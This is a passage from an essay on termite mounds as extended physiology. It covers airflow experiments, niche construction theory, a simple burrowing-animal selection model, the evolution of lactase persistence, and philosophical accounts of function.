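The evidence for regulation is better for water than for oxygen. The termites need a damp nest, but much of their range has heavy summer rain and very dry winters. In winter, workers replace the water the nest loses by digging down to wet soil and bringing water up, either in their bodies or in lumps of mud. In summer, when rain seeps into the nest, they carry wet soil out of it and up into the mound.

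Termite workers also build the mound by bringing up soil, which becomes part of it. Laland and colleagues report that when researchers let extra water seep into the ground, termites moved more soil upward, which would tend to counteract the added water.

The fungus combs help steady the humidity over shorter periods. They hold about 50 liters of water, absorbing moisture when the humidity rises above about 80% and releasing it when the humidity falls below that. The termites had to build the combs, but they do no work when the combs absorb or release moisture. Darlington and colleagues found that the Kenyan nests they studied lost up to 13 liters of water a day, or about 5 liters after subtracting the moisture already in the outside air. Most of this water came from the soil.

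Turner's figures for humidity have varied somewhat, from 70% in 2002 to about 80% in 2014 and 60–70% in 2026. The change in his figures for soil matters more. In 2002 he wrote that termites add about a cubic yard of soil to the mound each year, replacing what erodes. *Extended physiology of an insect-built structure* (Turner, 2004), an abstract for a conference talk, gives the amount as about a cubic meter. In 2014 and 2026 his figure was about 250 kg. A cubic yard of dry soil weighs roughly a ton, so the latest figure is about a quarter of the first.

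An average mound contains about five cubic yards of soil. Termites would replace all of it in about five years at the earlier rate and in about twenty, the usual lifespan of a queen, at the later rate. Turner describes the mound as a process and not really an object, but at the later rate it looks more like a well-maintained building.

### What moves the air?

Gas takes about four days to diffuse two meters, which is too slow for a large colony, so something has to move the air in bulk. Lüscher thought the colony's own heat did this. Warm air would rise from the nest through the chimney, cool near the surface and sink through the outer tunnels, where it would exchange gases with the outside through the porous walls. The system would also regulate itself, because a colony that produced more heat would drive a faster current and cool itself down.

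Turner objected that an underground nest stays at a fairly steady temperature anyway, so it doesn't need an air conditioner, and that capping the mounds did not change the temperature of the nests. He also failed to find Lüscher's circulation when he traced the movement of air in Namibian mounds. He concluded that wind moves the air, pushing it in through one side of the mound and sucking it out through the other. Because wind comes in gusts, the air moves in and out as it does in a lung. In a talk that the Harvard Gazette (2010) covered, he said the surface tunnels block the strongest gusts but let gentler pulses through, so that fresh air sloshes into the deeper parts of the mound.

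All of this evidence was indirect. Researchers had measured temperatures or injected a gas and timed how quickly it cleared, but they had no reliable measurements of the average airflow itself. L. Mahadevan, a professor at Harvard, was surprised to learn how little anyone had tested these ideas. According to Harvard SEAS's *How termites ventilate*, he and two colleagues, Hunter King and Samuel Ocko, worked out a plan for testing them with Turner's help. The possible explanations make different predictions:

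| What drives the air | Air in the surface tunnels | If the colony dies |
|---|---|---|
| The colony's heat (Lüscher) | Sinks day and night | Flow stops |
| Gusty wind (Turner) | Moves back and forth, more in strong wind | Flow continues |
| Daily heating and cooling | Rises by day, sinks at night | Flow continues |

In *Termite mounds harness diurnal temperature oscillations for ventilation* (2015), King, Ocko and Mahadevan report on 25 mounds built by *Odontotermes obesus*, another fungus-growing termite, in Bangalore, India. Each mound has a central chimney surrounded by hollow vertical ridges, called flutes. The air inside moves at only a few centimeters per second, too slowly for ordinary instruments to measure, so the researchers built a probe from three tiny glass beads in a row. A pulse of current warms the middle bead, and the moving air carries more of the heat to one outer bead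 than to the other. The researchers could leave the probe in place for only about five minutes, because termites attack foreign objects and often start covering them with building material within ten minutes.

In the 78 flutes measured, air generally rose slowly during the day and sank faster at night. The thin flutes warm up sooner than the thick middle of the mound, so by day air rises in the flutes and sinks in the chimney. At night the flutes cool first and the current reverses.

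An abandoned mound had the same daily pattern, which it shouldn't have had if the colony's heat were driving the air. One abandoned mound is a small sample, and its flow was weaker at night than in live mounds, so a living colony may contribute something. But Lüscher's current also requires a warm nest, and in the mound where the team measured it, the nest was nearly always the coolest part of the central axis.

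Wind did not explain the air movement inside the mound either. The mound's walls are full of pores about five thousandths of a millimeter across. Gas can diffuse through them, but they almost completely block a breeze. The researchers calculated that a wind of five meters per second would push air through the wall at no more than 0.01 mm per second, about a thousand times slower than the air inside was moving. When they aimed a powerful fan at a mound, it produced no gusts inside.

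They also checked whether such small differences in temperature could move enough air. For a simple loop of pipe that is warmer on one side than the other, the speed of the air is

speed = gαΔTr² / 16ν

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, α is the fraction by which air expands per degree, ΔT is the difference in temperature, r is the radius of the pipe and ν is the viscosity of air divided by its density. A difference of 3°C and a radius of 3 cm give about 35 cm per second. This is some ten times faster than the flow they measured, probably because real tunnels have narrow stretches that hold the air back. The calculation therefore shows that the heating is sufficient, but it isn't much use for predicting the actual speed.

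### A test on Turner's own termites

A proponent of wind-driven ventilation could object that the Indian mounds stood in a shady forest with very little wind. Ocko and colleagues (2017), including Turner, answered this in *Solar-powered ventilation of African termite mounds* by taking the probe to Namibia, where *M. michaelseni* builds in the open. They made 121 measurements in about 30 mounds in April and May of 2014 and 2015.

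The sun was the main driver there too. Sunlight strikes the mounds directly and heats the side facing it more than the others, so the pattern of airflow depends on direction as well as time of day. When the researchers accounted for both, the correlation between temperature differences and airflow was 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Wind had some effect between 11 in the morning and 5 in the afternoon, when stronger wind went with larger fluctuations in the flow (a correlation of 0.51). But many of the largest fluctuations came at night, when there was little or no wind. About 90% of the time, the fluctuations were smaller than the average flow, so the air sped up and slowed down in one direction rather than moving in and out.

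Turner's earlier observations may still have been correct. The researchers worked in the dry season, when the termites build less and the mounds let less air through their walls. They suggest that termites might open tunnels to the outside at other times of year, which would let wind help ventilate the mounds. Direct measurements in the rainy season could settle this.

Karibi-Botoye and colleagues call solar-powered ventilation the most widely accepted mechanism. They also stress how varied termite mounds are, with nearly 3,000 termite species and different designs even within a species. In *Cubitermes* mounds, for example, gas moves mainly by diffusion, while wind ventilates some *Macrotermes* mounds. In southern Kenya, *Macrotermes subhyalinus* builds mounds with large open shafts. *Termite mound architecture regulates nest temperature and correlates with species identities of symbiotic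 fungi* describes how wind draws air out of the top of these mounds and in through lower openings. *M. michaelseni* lives in the same region but builds closed mounds.

Direct measurements make it very doubtful that closed *Macrotermes* mounds work as wind-driven lungs in the dry season, though Turner still describes the mound that way in his 2026 paper.

### An organ without the wind

King and his colleagues also compare the mound to a lung. It removes carbon dioxide from the nest whether wind or sunlight moves the air. An animal breathes with muscles that run on its food, but termites don't push the air through the mound. In Turner's terms, the air flows downhill, and the uphill work is lifting the soil. The termites spend their energy building a structure in which air flows where they need it.

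The change of mechanism is a bigger problem for Turner's account of regulation. In his 2002 version, termites in a stuffy nest build the mound higher to catch more wind, which won't help much if wind contributes little to ventilation. The equation for air speed doesn't include the mound's height either, because a taller loop's extra friction cancels its extra push. Building upward might still help a little, since a taller mound would have more wall for gas to escape through.

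The carbon dioxide measurements don't suggest very tight control. In the Indian mound that King and his colleagues sampled for a day, carbon dioxide in the nest reached nearly 6% in the daytime and fell much lower at night. Outdoor air contains about 0.04%. In Namibia the level stayed close to 5% all day. Turner's figure of 19% oxygen would normally go with only 2 or 3% carbon dioxide, and Ocko and his colleagues note that earlier work found lower levels at other times of year. So the air seems to vary by the hour in one species and by the season in the other. Slow changes like these are compatible with Turner's later view that termites mainly resist sudden changes, but they are harder to reconcile with the idea that termites keep the air at a set level.

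The Namibian results suggest another way termites could control their air. Carbon dioxide was about as high just inside the outer wall as in the nest, so the slow step was getting through the wall. Termites could let out more gas by thinning the wall or making holes in it. *The architectural design of smart ventilation and drainage systems in termite nests* describes termites as frequently opening and closing small holes in response to carbon dioxide and the breeze outside. *O. obesus*, however, seems to fill every hole it can find. Neither airflow study raised the carbon dioxide in a nest to see how the termites would respond. That experiment would be the most direct test of whether the mound works as a regulated lung or is just well ventilated.

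### Is all niche construction physiology?

Laland and colleagues generalize from worms and termites to the claim that "niche construction is externalized physiology". A termite species in a hot, dry place could evolve a thicker skin that loses less water, or build a damp nest. They regard these as two means to the same end. This is a change for Laland and Odling-Smee, who in 2005 had considered counting artifacts as parts of organisms and decided against it.

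The claim works well for the damp nest but less well for everything else that the same authors call niche construction, which includes using up food and dumping waste, sometimes to the organism's own harm. They could reply that bodies also produce waste as a normal part of physiology. That is true, but a heap of dung that slowly makes a burrow unlivable is not much like an organ. It seems better to say that all organisms have physiological effects on their surroundings, and that the affected surroundings sometimes also do physiological work for the organism, since only those cases support the comparison with lungs and kidneys.

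### Whose organ is it?

Even if a termite mound is a lung, it isn't obvious whether the lung belongs to the termites or to the fungus they grow. The termites do all of the building, but Turner wrote in 2002 that the fungus uses oxygen about five times as fast as they do. At that rate, the fungus accounts for about 83% of the oxygen the two use together.

Turner suggested that *Termitomyces* may even be manipulating the termites into building a nest with air that suits it and not its competitors. Termites accidentally bring in the spores of other fungi, such as *Xylaria*, a common wood-rotting fungus that could quickly overrun the slower-growing *Termitomyces*. These competitors don't grow in a healthy nest, most likely because it contains too much carbon dioxide. If Turner is right, the mound would be an extended phenotype of the fungus, much as a cricket's fatal jump can be an extended phenotype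 of the hairworm inside it.

Supporting this guess would take evidence that different strains of fungus lead the same kind of termite to build differently. The Kenyan mounds don't provide that evidence because, although open and closed mounds there tend to contain different species of fungus, different species of termite also build them. The termites could be responsible for both differences, or the climate inside each kind of mound might favor a particular fungus.

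A lung belongs to the whole organism, even if one part uses most of the oxygen, as a sprinter's leg muscles do. Turner similarly treats the insects, fungus, nest and mound as one extended organism. But a person's muscles and lungs have the same genes and depend on the same eggs or sperm to pass them on, while termites and fungi have separate lines of descent. Turner argues that they are united by a shared physiological interest in keeping the nest as it is.

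Sharing a need for air can't be enough to make something part of the colony, though. If Darlington and her colleagues were right about the excess carbon dioxide, the Kenyan nests they studied were also ventilating tree roots, and few people would call a tree part of the colony. There is a better case for including the fungus, because it feeds the termites, and they feed it and maintain the mound. It is harder to say how far such an organism extends, but if it includes the fungus, the mound's function comes from both the termites that build it and the fungus, which does most of the respiring.

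### Adapting to oneself

Biologists usually think of adaptation as a good fit between an organism and its environment. Worker termites fit their damp, stuffy nest very well. But if the nest and mound are part of the organism, the termites seem to have adapted to themselves. Turner (2004), in *Extended Phenotypes and Extended Organisms*, presented this as a paradox for Dawkins's view.

Separating the levels of adaptation is one way to avoid saying that something adapts to itself. A liver cell is suited to the blood around it, and the animal that contains both is suited to the forest where it lives. Similarly, a worker termite can be adapted to the nest, and the colony with its mound can be adapted to the savanna. This seems right for termites, at least if a colony is enough like a single animal. It is less convincing for earthworms, because a field of unrelated worms is not much like an animal.

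Turner prefers to redefine adaptation. In his 2026 paper, an organism is best adapted when it needs the least work to keep itself going. An earthworm could reduce that work by evolving better nephridia or by improving the soil, and both would count as adaptation, wherever one draws the line between the worm and its environment. But natural selection favors organisms that leave more descendants, and those are not always the ones that need the least work. A termite colony puts a great deal of work into raising winged males and females that fly off to start new colonies. A colony that raised none would need less work to keep itself going but would leave no descendants.

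Explanations based on natural selection also need the distinction between organism and environment that Turner wants to remove. Laland and his co-authors argue that because *Macrotermes* can make its own damp surroundings, selection now favors termites that are good at building, where it might otherwise have favored termites whose bodies save water. In this explanation, the mound is one of the conditions that determine which termites do well, so it has to be part of their environment, even if it is also part of the colony.

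## How built environments change the selection of their builders

If a mound helps to determine which termites leave descendants, then termites influence their own evolution by building it. In 1983 the geneticist Richard Lewontin described this kind of influence with two pairs of equations, and Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman (2003), in *Niche Construction*, made them the basis of a theory. O stands for the state of the organisms in a population, and E for the state of their environment. Lewontin thought that biologists usually assume

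dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(E)

The first equation means that the way organisms change over time depends both on what they are already like and on their environment. The second means that the environment changes only because of other things in the environment, as when a region's climate dries out. Lewontin proposed a different pair:

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(O, E)

Here the organisms also help to change the environment, which in turn affects how they evolve.

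The older pair is still right for some cases. Why Evolution Is True's *Niche construction* (2017), a blog post by a critic of the theory, gives the example of polar bears, whose white fur had no effect on the color of snow. Spiders fit the newer pair better. Many evolved sticky webs, which hold prey but could also trap the spider. These spiders now have an oil on their legs that protects them from the glue, or they leave some of the web's spokes dry and walk on those. Both traits are useful because the spiders build sticky webs.

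Lewontin's f and g could be almost any functions, so his equations predict nothing until those functions are specified. Tanaka, Godfrey-Smith and Kerr (2021) treat the equations as a heuristic and develop them into a model. Since the 1930s, biologists have often pictured evolution as a population climbing a landscape in which height represents fitness, meaning success at surviving and reproducing. This picture is awkward if the organisms keep changing the landscape. Tanaka and his co-authors instead describe evolution as movement on two landscapes at once. The height of each landscape depends on both the organisms' phenotype and their environment.

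### What builders leave behind

Odling-Smee and his co-authors define niche construction as the process by which organisms modify their own or each other's niches through their metabolism, activities and choices. Uller and Helantera (2017) explain that "niche" here means the sum of all the selection pressures on a population, not a place to live. An animal can therefore construct a niche without making anything. If it moves from a hot hillside to a cool valley, it has changed the selection pressures it faces.

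Most changes that organisms make to their surroundings disappear too quickly to affect evolution. Spider webs seldom last long either, and spiders don't inherit them. But spiders do inherit genes for web-building and keep making new webs, so there is nearly always a web around to exert selection. For example, some *Cyclosa* spiders put dummy spiders in their webs, probably to distract birds, a habit that would be useless without a web.

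In other cases, the changed surroundings outlast the organisms that changed them. Odling-Smee and colleagues call this ecological inheritance. According to a glossary from the University of St Andrews, organisms inherit one or more selection pressures that earlier organisms modified. A cuckoo chick inherits a foster nest because its mother laid her egg there. Cuckoo chicks have since evolved to hatch early, push the host's eggs out of the nest and beg with a call that sounds like a whole brood. The soil that earthworms improve lasts for many generations, and the oxygen that photosynthetic bacteria began to release has been building up for billions of years.

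Ecological inheritance is the inheritance of environments that other organisms have changed. Odling-Smee and his colleagues compare it to inheriting property. Genes have to be copied to be passed on, but a changed environment, such as altered soil, only has to last. An animal gets its genes once, from its parents, but it can inherit a changed environment at any age and from any neighbor, related or not. Offspring can even change the selection pressures on their own parents.

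The philosopher Kim Sterelny objected that the term covers too many different things. Laland and colleagues replied with the example of three closely related species of tree frog whose eggs must stay moist. One lays them in water, another lays them in trees and regularly urinates on them, and the third makes a nest of mucus bubbles. The methods differ, but all three reduce the selection for drought-resistant eggs. They conceded that some of their examples might not be inheritance on a strict definition, but they cared more about the effect on selection, which doesn't depend on the name.

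### A model with two genes

In the 1990s, Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman began to model the effects of niche construction mathematically, using two genes. The first gene affects how much an organism adds to some resource in the environment. The amount of the resource depends on how common the allele for adding to it has been over many generations, not just the current one. The second gene doesn't affect the resource, but the amount of the resource determines which of that gene's alleles does better.

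A simple example with invented numbers shows why this causes delays. Suppose that some burrowing animals improve the soil by digging, and that soil quality runs from 0 to 1. Each generation, the soil keeps 90% of its previous quality and gains a little from digging:

soil quality = 0.9 × soil quality one generation ago + 0.1 × share of animals that dig

The second gene affects the animals' skin. Thin skin is an advantage in good, moist soil but a disadvantage in poor soil, where the animal dries out:

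young per thin-skinned animal ÷ young per thick-skinned animal = 0.8 + 0.4 × soil quality

Thin skin therefore becomes rarer when soil quality is below 0.5 and more common when it is above 0.5. To keep the arithmetic easy, assume that each animal has one copy of each gene and that skin type passes straight from parent to young. At the start, no animal digs, soil quality is 0 and half of the animals have thin skin. Then all animals dig for 20 generations, and after that none do.

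| Generation | Animals that dig | Soil quality | Animals with thin skin after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| 6 | 100% | 0.47 | 37% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.65 | 41% |
| 20 | 100% | 0.88 | 68% |
| 25 | 0% | 0.52 | 74% |
| 30 | 0% | 0.31 | 69% |

For the first six generations, the soil improves but thin skin becomes rarer, because the soil still isn't good enough to favor it. Thin skin does not get back above 50% until generation 15. When the digging stops after generation 20, thin skin keeps spreading for another five generations, because soil quality takes that long to fall below 0.5. Anyone who counted only the animals currently digging would predict the wrong direction of change in 11 of the first 25 generations.

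The delay occurs only because the soil keeps some of its earlier quality. If it kept none, thin skin would start to spread as soon as digging began and start to decline as soon as digging ended. In the example, about a third of what one generation adds is still there ten generations later. Fogarty and Wade (2022), in *Niche construction in quantitative traits*, also use a resource that decays this way, so recent generations matter most. They note that a model could instead count all past generations equally or give the earliest ones the most weight. Giving the earliest ones more weight would lengthen the delay.

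In *Seven Reasons (Not) to Neglect Niche Construction*, Laland and Sterelny (2006) describe evolutionary momentum, in which a population keeps changing in the same direction after selection on the niche-constructing gene has stopped or reversed, and evolutionary inertia, in which a population at equilibrium takes longer than usual to leave it. In some of the models, an allele that would otherwise have died out takes over the population. In the burrowing example, thin skin would disappear if the animals never dug, but would eventually replace thick skin if they dug forever.

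The niche-constructing allele can spread too, even if digging reduces the digger's fitness. If the soil around each digger improves more than the soil elsewhere, thin-skinned animals will do best near diggers, and after a while the same animals will tend to carry both alleles. As thin skin spreads, the digging allele spreads with it. Laland and Sterelny cite a model by Silver and Di Paolo in which niche-constructing alleles take over a population in roughly this way.

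This requires location to matter, which it doesn't in the burrowing example because all the animals share the same soil. *Niche Construction on Environmental Gradients* describes a model with a grid of 40,000 cells, each containing one animal that changes the resource there. The resource also renews itself and runs down on its own. If those processes are fast enough, the animals' contribution hardly matters.

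Models like these show that niche construction can have such effects, but they don't show that it often does. Laland and Sterelny acknowledge that the two-gene models are specialized, but say other mathematical methods give consistent results. To apply the burrowing example to real worms, researchers would need to know how fast soil loses its quality and how strongly that quality affects survival, both of which are hard to measure over many generations.

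Genes sometimes preserve evidence that an organism's changes to its environment have altered selection. Aphids change the plants they feed on so that the sap contains more cysteine, an amino acid that aphids can't make themselves. *Buchnera*, bacteria that live inside the aphids, have a gene for making cysteine. In some *Buchnera*, mutations have disabled this gene, apparently because the sap provides enough cysteine that selection no longer maintains it.

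### Soil that outlasts its termites

The soil in the burrowing example loses a tenth of its quality every generation. Some real soils last much longer relative to the lifespans of the organisms that made them. Heuweltjies (Afrikaans for "little hills") are low mounds of soil altered by termites in western South Africa. Turner describes heuweltjies up to about 4,000 years old, although the colonies in them live for only three or four years. If one colony followed another without a break, the oldest mounds would have housed at least a thousand colonies each.

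A termite colony that settles in a heuweltjie gets soil that it could never have made in its own short life. Turner calls lasting environments of this kind persistors, and argues that, like heredity, they can make later generations resemble earlier ones. Colonies a thousand years apart may face similar conditions, and so live in similar ways, partly because they live in the same soil.

Like an old badger burrow, though, a heuweltjie lasts without being copied. Evolution by natural selection also requires some variants to become more common than others. Heuweltjies might meet this condition in a limited way. If some held water better and therefore attracted termites that kept them in repair, those would last longer, and after a few thousand years most surviving heuweltjies would hold water well. It is harder to see how improvements could accumulate, as they do in the evolution of an eye, if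 a good heuweltjie never leads to more like it.

*A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* presents a simple model in which two types of unit need the same resources and change the selection pressures they are under. Under some conditions both types survive, although competition might be expected to eliminate one of them. The paper suggests that the process could lead to cumulative evolution, but the model is only a proof of concept.

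Even if persistors function partly like heredity, a colony's soil can pass to unrelated termites and plants, while its genes pass only to its descendants. A heuweltjie is therefore a poor way for termites to benefit their own line, unless their offspring tend to settle nearby.

### Dairying and the ability to digest milk

A niche-constructing trait does not have to be genetic. The woodpecker finch of the Galápagos Islands uses cactus spines to dig insects out from under bark, a skill each bird develops partly by learning. Odling-Smee and his co-authors think that using spines probably created selection for a bill that can hold a tool, rather than for the long tongue and sharp bill that true woodpeckers use for this job. This selection does not require an allele for using spines. Similarly, an architect's building can change selection on the people who live in it even though it is not an extended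 phenotype.

The best-known human example is dairying. Babies digest lactose, the sugar in milk, with an enzyme called lactase. Most mammals, including most humans, make much less lactase after they stop nursing, but people with lactase persistence keep making it as adults. The alleles responsible are most common in populations with a long history of dairy farming.

The traditional niche-construction explanation is that people began to keep animals for milk, which made lactase persistence useful, so alleles for it spread. Some researchers used to think the alleles became common first and allowed people to take up dairying. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) reports that later work showed dairying came first. Laland credits this finding to researchers sympathetic to niche construction theory. His skeptical co-authors see no significance in the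 earlier mistake, because standard evolutionary theory can explain either order.

*Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, published by Richard Evershed and colleagues in 2022, challenged the next part of the explanation by testing whether the allele had spread fastest where and when people used the most milk, as one might expect if milk made it useful. The researchers mapped 9,000 years of milk use in Europe from about 7,000 traces of fat in pottery from more than 550 archaeological sites, and compared the map with ancient DNA. People had used milk widely since they began farming, but the main European allele for lactase persistence did not become common until thousands of years later. The amount of milk people used explained the allele's spread no better than assuming that selection had been equally strong everywhere since farming began.

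The delay alone is unsurprising, because a rare allele takes a long time to become common even when it is very useful. If 1 in 10,000 copies of a gene is the helpful allele, and carriers leave 5% more children than other people, the allele needs about 140 generations, or roughly 4,000 years, to reach 10%. Slow environmental change, like that of the soil in the burrowing example, does not explain the delay, because milk was already plentiful. Milk use also does not predict where the allele spread, which is a more serious problem than the delay.

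Evershed and his colleagues also looked at about 500,000 living people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. People without the allele for lactase persistence drank nearly as much milk as people with it, and did not have consistently worse health or fewer children. The researchers suggest that ancient people without the allele drank milk too, and usually suffered nothing worse than cramps or diarrhea. But in a famine or an epidemic, diarrhea could kill someone who was already weak. Proxies for these dangers, such as swings in population size and settlement density, predicted the allele's spread better than milk use did.

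A later study makes even this link uncertain. In *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, Evan Irving-Pease and colleagues (2024) used ancient DNA to estimate that the allele for lactase persistence began to spread about 6,000 years ago, after many others in the same stretch of DNA. One of these, which affects how the body uses energy and may have helped people survive famine, began to spread about 12,000 years ago, before anyone kept animals for milk. In living Europeans, it usually occurs together with the lactase persistence allele. The researchers suggest that this could explain why signs of famine seemed to predict the spread of lactase persistence.

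Dairying still seems necessary, since it is hard to see how digesting lactose could help adults who never had milk. But dairying may not have been enough without hunger or disease. If crowded settlements spread disease, people created some of that danger too, so it could also count as niche construction. That would make the theory harder to test, because an advocate could explain the allele by milk, crowding or any other change people had made. The theory is useful here only if it leads researchers to say in advance which change mattered and what they expect to find.

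### Is niche construction an evolutionary process?

In their book, Odling-Smee and his co-authors argued that biologists should regard niche construction as the second major participant in evolution, after natural selection. Manning and Godfray (2004), in *Niche Markets*, reviewed the book as a work of advocacy and called its claims bold. Dawkins wrote in the same year that biologists should drop the phrase "niche construction".

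Dawkins objected that the phrase "niche construction" covers two different things. A beaver that builds a dam constructs its niche, because natural selection shaped dam-building for its effects on the beaver's surroundings. An organism only changes its niche if it alters its surroundings as a by-product of something else, as bacteria did when their photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen. Dawkins was happy to study niche construction in the narrower sense, since he regarded it as part of the extended phenotype.

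Laland and his co-authors answered a similar objection from Sterelny by distinguishing two effects a trait can have on selection. When a dam affects the success of alleles for dam-building, it matters a great deal whether the dam is an adaptation. But a dam, like a burrow, also affects selection on unrelated traits, and for that effect it doesn't matter whether the dam is an adaptation. Oxygen in the air favors organisms that can tolerate it whether or not releasing it was an adaptation. They did accept that selection can shape an adaptation in a way that it can't shape a by-product, which is why a weaverbird's nest is much more intricate than a heap of the bird's droppings.

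This seems a good reply, but it supports only the modest conclusion that by-products can matter as much to evolution as dams do, so biologists should study both. It doesn't follow that one word should cover both, and "construction" suggests dams more than by-products.

The skeptics in the 2014 paper raised a different objection. They think it is a category error to list niche construction alongside natural selection as an evolutionary process. They define evolution as change in how common genetic variants are in a population, and recognize four processes that cause it: natural selection, mutation, migration and genetic drift, which is change by chance. Niche construction changes how common a variant is only through these processes. For example, the start of dairying and a change in climate can both make a variant more useful, but natural selection spreads it in each case.

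Laland replied that constructed surroundings respond to the population living in them, unlike a climate. In the burrowing example, the soil improves only while animals dig, so its future condition depends on the frequency of an allele. Organisms also change their surroundings in consistent directions, guided by genes or learning. He counts anything that systematically biases selection as an evolutionary process. The skeptics pointed out that biologists had studied many such feedbacks long before the theory existed. For instance, predators and prey change the selection on each other, as do males and females of a species when females choose their mates.

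Some biologists say that niche construction is itself a product of natural selection and therefore explains nothing further. Odling-Smee and his co-authors answer that earlier organisms had already altered the environments in which that selection took place. One could trace this back to the beginning of life without finding that either came first. This is a convincing reason to include niche construction in the explanation, but it doesn't show that niche construction is the same kind of process as selection.

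The disagreement is partly about the word "process", and the skeptics' narrower use seems clearer. The burrowing example, for instance, needs no new mechanism of evolution, because the soil determines how many young each animal has and ordinary selection acts on those differences. Both sides agree that standard theory could in principle make all the same predictions. Laland thinks biologists using it often didn't make them, because they weren't looking for feedback that lasted for generations. The skeptics answer that anyone with a new approach can discover something by picking a neglected subject.

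Another part of the dispute is substantive. Laland thinks niche construction usually makes the environment suit its builder better, at least in the short term, because organisms that regularly spoiled their own surroundings would not survive. The skeptics see no such general tendency. They cite parasites whose competition inside a host makes them use it up faster and kill it sooner. They argue that niche construction, unlike natural selection, has no way of keeping helpful changes and discarding harmful ones. Laland agrees that changes can help at first but do harm as they build up.

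In principle, researchers could settle this by taking a fair sample of the changes organisms make and measuring how each affects the organism that made it. The skeptics and Laland disagree about how easy that would be. One difficulty is deciding what to include, since the theory's definition covers even the warm air around a mammal's body and the chemicals that seep from its corpse. Including every such change would probably make most niche construction look neutral, while including only nests and dams would make it look helpful. The encyclopedia OECS still describes the theory's importance for evolution as an open question.

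### What selection does not explain about the web

Niche construction theory explains how an artifact can affect the evolution of its maker, but it doesn't explain what the artifact is for. Three species of snail in Israel's Negev desert eat lichens that grow just under the surface of limestone. The snails have to eat the rock to reach the lichens, and they turn about a ton of it per hectare into soil every year. The soil affects the whole desert ecosystem, and probably the selection on many of its organisms. Yet Laland and his co-authors agree that making soil is not the function of the snails' feeding.

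When something in the environment changes selection, the traits it favors can gain functions, but it usually does not gain the function of producing those traits. Sticky webs favored spiders with oil on their legs, so on the selected-effects account the oil has the function of keeping spiders from getting stuck, but it does not follow that the web has the function of producing oily legs. Similarly, many organisms have an enzyme that protects their cells from damage by oxygen. The enzyme has that function because photosynthetic organisms filled the air with oxygen, but the oxygen does not have the function of producing the enzyme.

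A change to the environment isn't an extension of the organism that makes it just because some organism benefits. When ragweed grows on bare ground, it changes the soil in ways that favor asters, which later replace it. But ragweed did not evolve to help its competitors. A spider's web is for catching flies because flies feed the spider, and that would be true even if webs had never changed the selection on any other trait.

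## How an artifact gets its function from its maker or user

A spider's web catches insects that feed the spider, and webs have done this for millions of years. The web's function might come from that history or from its present use. The selected-effects account relies on the history. The organizational and goal-contribution accounts rely on what webs do for spiders now, though they describe it differently.

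Philosophers developed these accounts mainly for organs, since artifacts seemed easier to explain. The philosopher Justin Garson writes that everyone understands what it means for a camera to malfunction, which is that it can't do what its manufacturer made it to do. It is more puzzling how a kidney could be supposed to do something, since nobody made it for a purpose. A web falls between the two because it has a maker, but the maker presumably had no plan.

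### A new web with an old purpose

Ruth Millikan, a philosopher who helped develop the selected-effects account, calls a thing's function its proper function. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she distinguished direct proper functions from derived ones. Roughly, a thing has the direct proper function of doing F if it is a copy of earlier things, the features it copies enabled them to do F, and it exists partly because they did F. A spider's spinning apparatus, which includes its silk glands and the nerves that control spinning, meets these conditions. The spider inherited the genes for it from ancestors that survived to breed because their apparatus made webs that caught food.

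Individual webs are harder to fit in, because spiders don't copy webs. A spider might spin one across the gap between a gutter and a drainpipe, and no earlier web need have had quite that shape. Millikan's derived proper functions cover such cases. Put simply, a thing has the derived proper function of doing F if

- some device produced it,
- that device has the proper function of bringing F about in the circumstances, and
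- the device normally does so by producing things like this one.

Millikan's own example is a chameleon whose skin matches its background. The skin may turn a color that no chameleon has had before, so selection can't have favored that color in the past. But selection did favor the mechanism that changes the skin, which hides the chameleon by matching whatever is behind it. Hiding the chameleon is therefore the new color's function too. Similarly, the spinning apparatus gets food for the spider by making webs that fit wherever the spider is, so a web by a drainpipe has the function of catching insects as soon as the spider finishes it.

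Organs and webs are more alike on this account than the two definitions suggest. Like a web, a heart isn't a copy of an earlier one, since parents pass on genes and each body builds its own heart. Millikan allows for this by counting things as a family if copied devices have the function of producing them. Hearts belong to such a family, so they have direct proper functions. By the same reasoning, webs in general could have the direct proper function of catching insects, and only the peculiarities of a particular web, such as an odd shape, would need a derived proper function.

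Millikan treats tools similarly. An intention has the function of getting itself carried out, because selection favored minds whose intentions led to successful action. A tool that someone makes to carry out an intention gets a derived function from that intention. If people then copy the tool because it works, the copies also have a direct function.

This helps with the main objection to the account as it applies to artifacts, raised by Dong and Piccinini, which is that a newly invented gadget can have a clear function without a history of selection. Millikan can answer that the gadget's function derives from its inventor's intention. Coelho Mollo's *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?* also mentions a simpler answer, that selection doesn't have to be biological. A designer who compares several designs and keeps the best one is selecting, and so is someone who works by trial and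 error.

Neither answer covers useful novelties that nobody intended. Dong and Piccinini give the example of a mutation that lets a bacterium digest a new kind of sugar. The mutation helps the bacterium at once, but on the selected-effects account it has no function yet. Similarly, the first sticky web would already have had the function of catching insects, because of the older parts of the spinning apparatus, but its glue would have had no function, even if many flies stuck to it. A defender of the account can say that the glue began as a lucky accident and gained a function once later spiders existed because of it. This delay seems a fairly minor drawback, since it might last only a few generations.

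In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) object more generally that if functions depend only on history, knowing a thing's function doesn't tell us what it does for its owner now. Defenders of the selected-effects account reply that only history, and not present usefulness, can separate real functions from useful accidents. Mossio and colleagues try to show that the way an organism currently works can also separate them.

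### Parts that help to keep themselves in existence

A candle flame keeps itself going by vaporizing wax, keeping the temperature high enough for burning and drawing in fresh air. These effects partly explain why the flame is still there. An organism also keeps itself going, but by making many different parts that do different jobs. Mossio and colleagues think this difference is why hearts have functions and the ingredients of a flame do not.

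On their account, a type of trait has a function in a system if and only if

- the trait contributes to maintaining the system's organization,
- that organization helps to produce and maintain the trait, and
- the system is self-maintaining and differentiated, which means that it produces distinct structures that contribute to its upkeep in different ways.

The heart meets all of these conditions, since the body it keeps alive feeds and repairs it. Later versions of the account replace the last condition with organizational closure, the mutual dependence among parts. A system that is closed in this sense still needs food and air.

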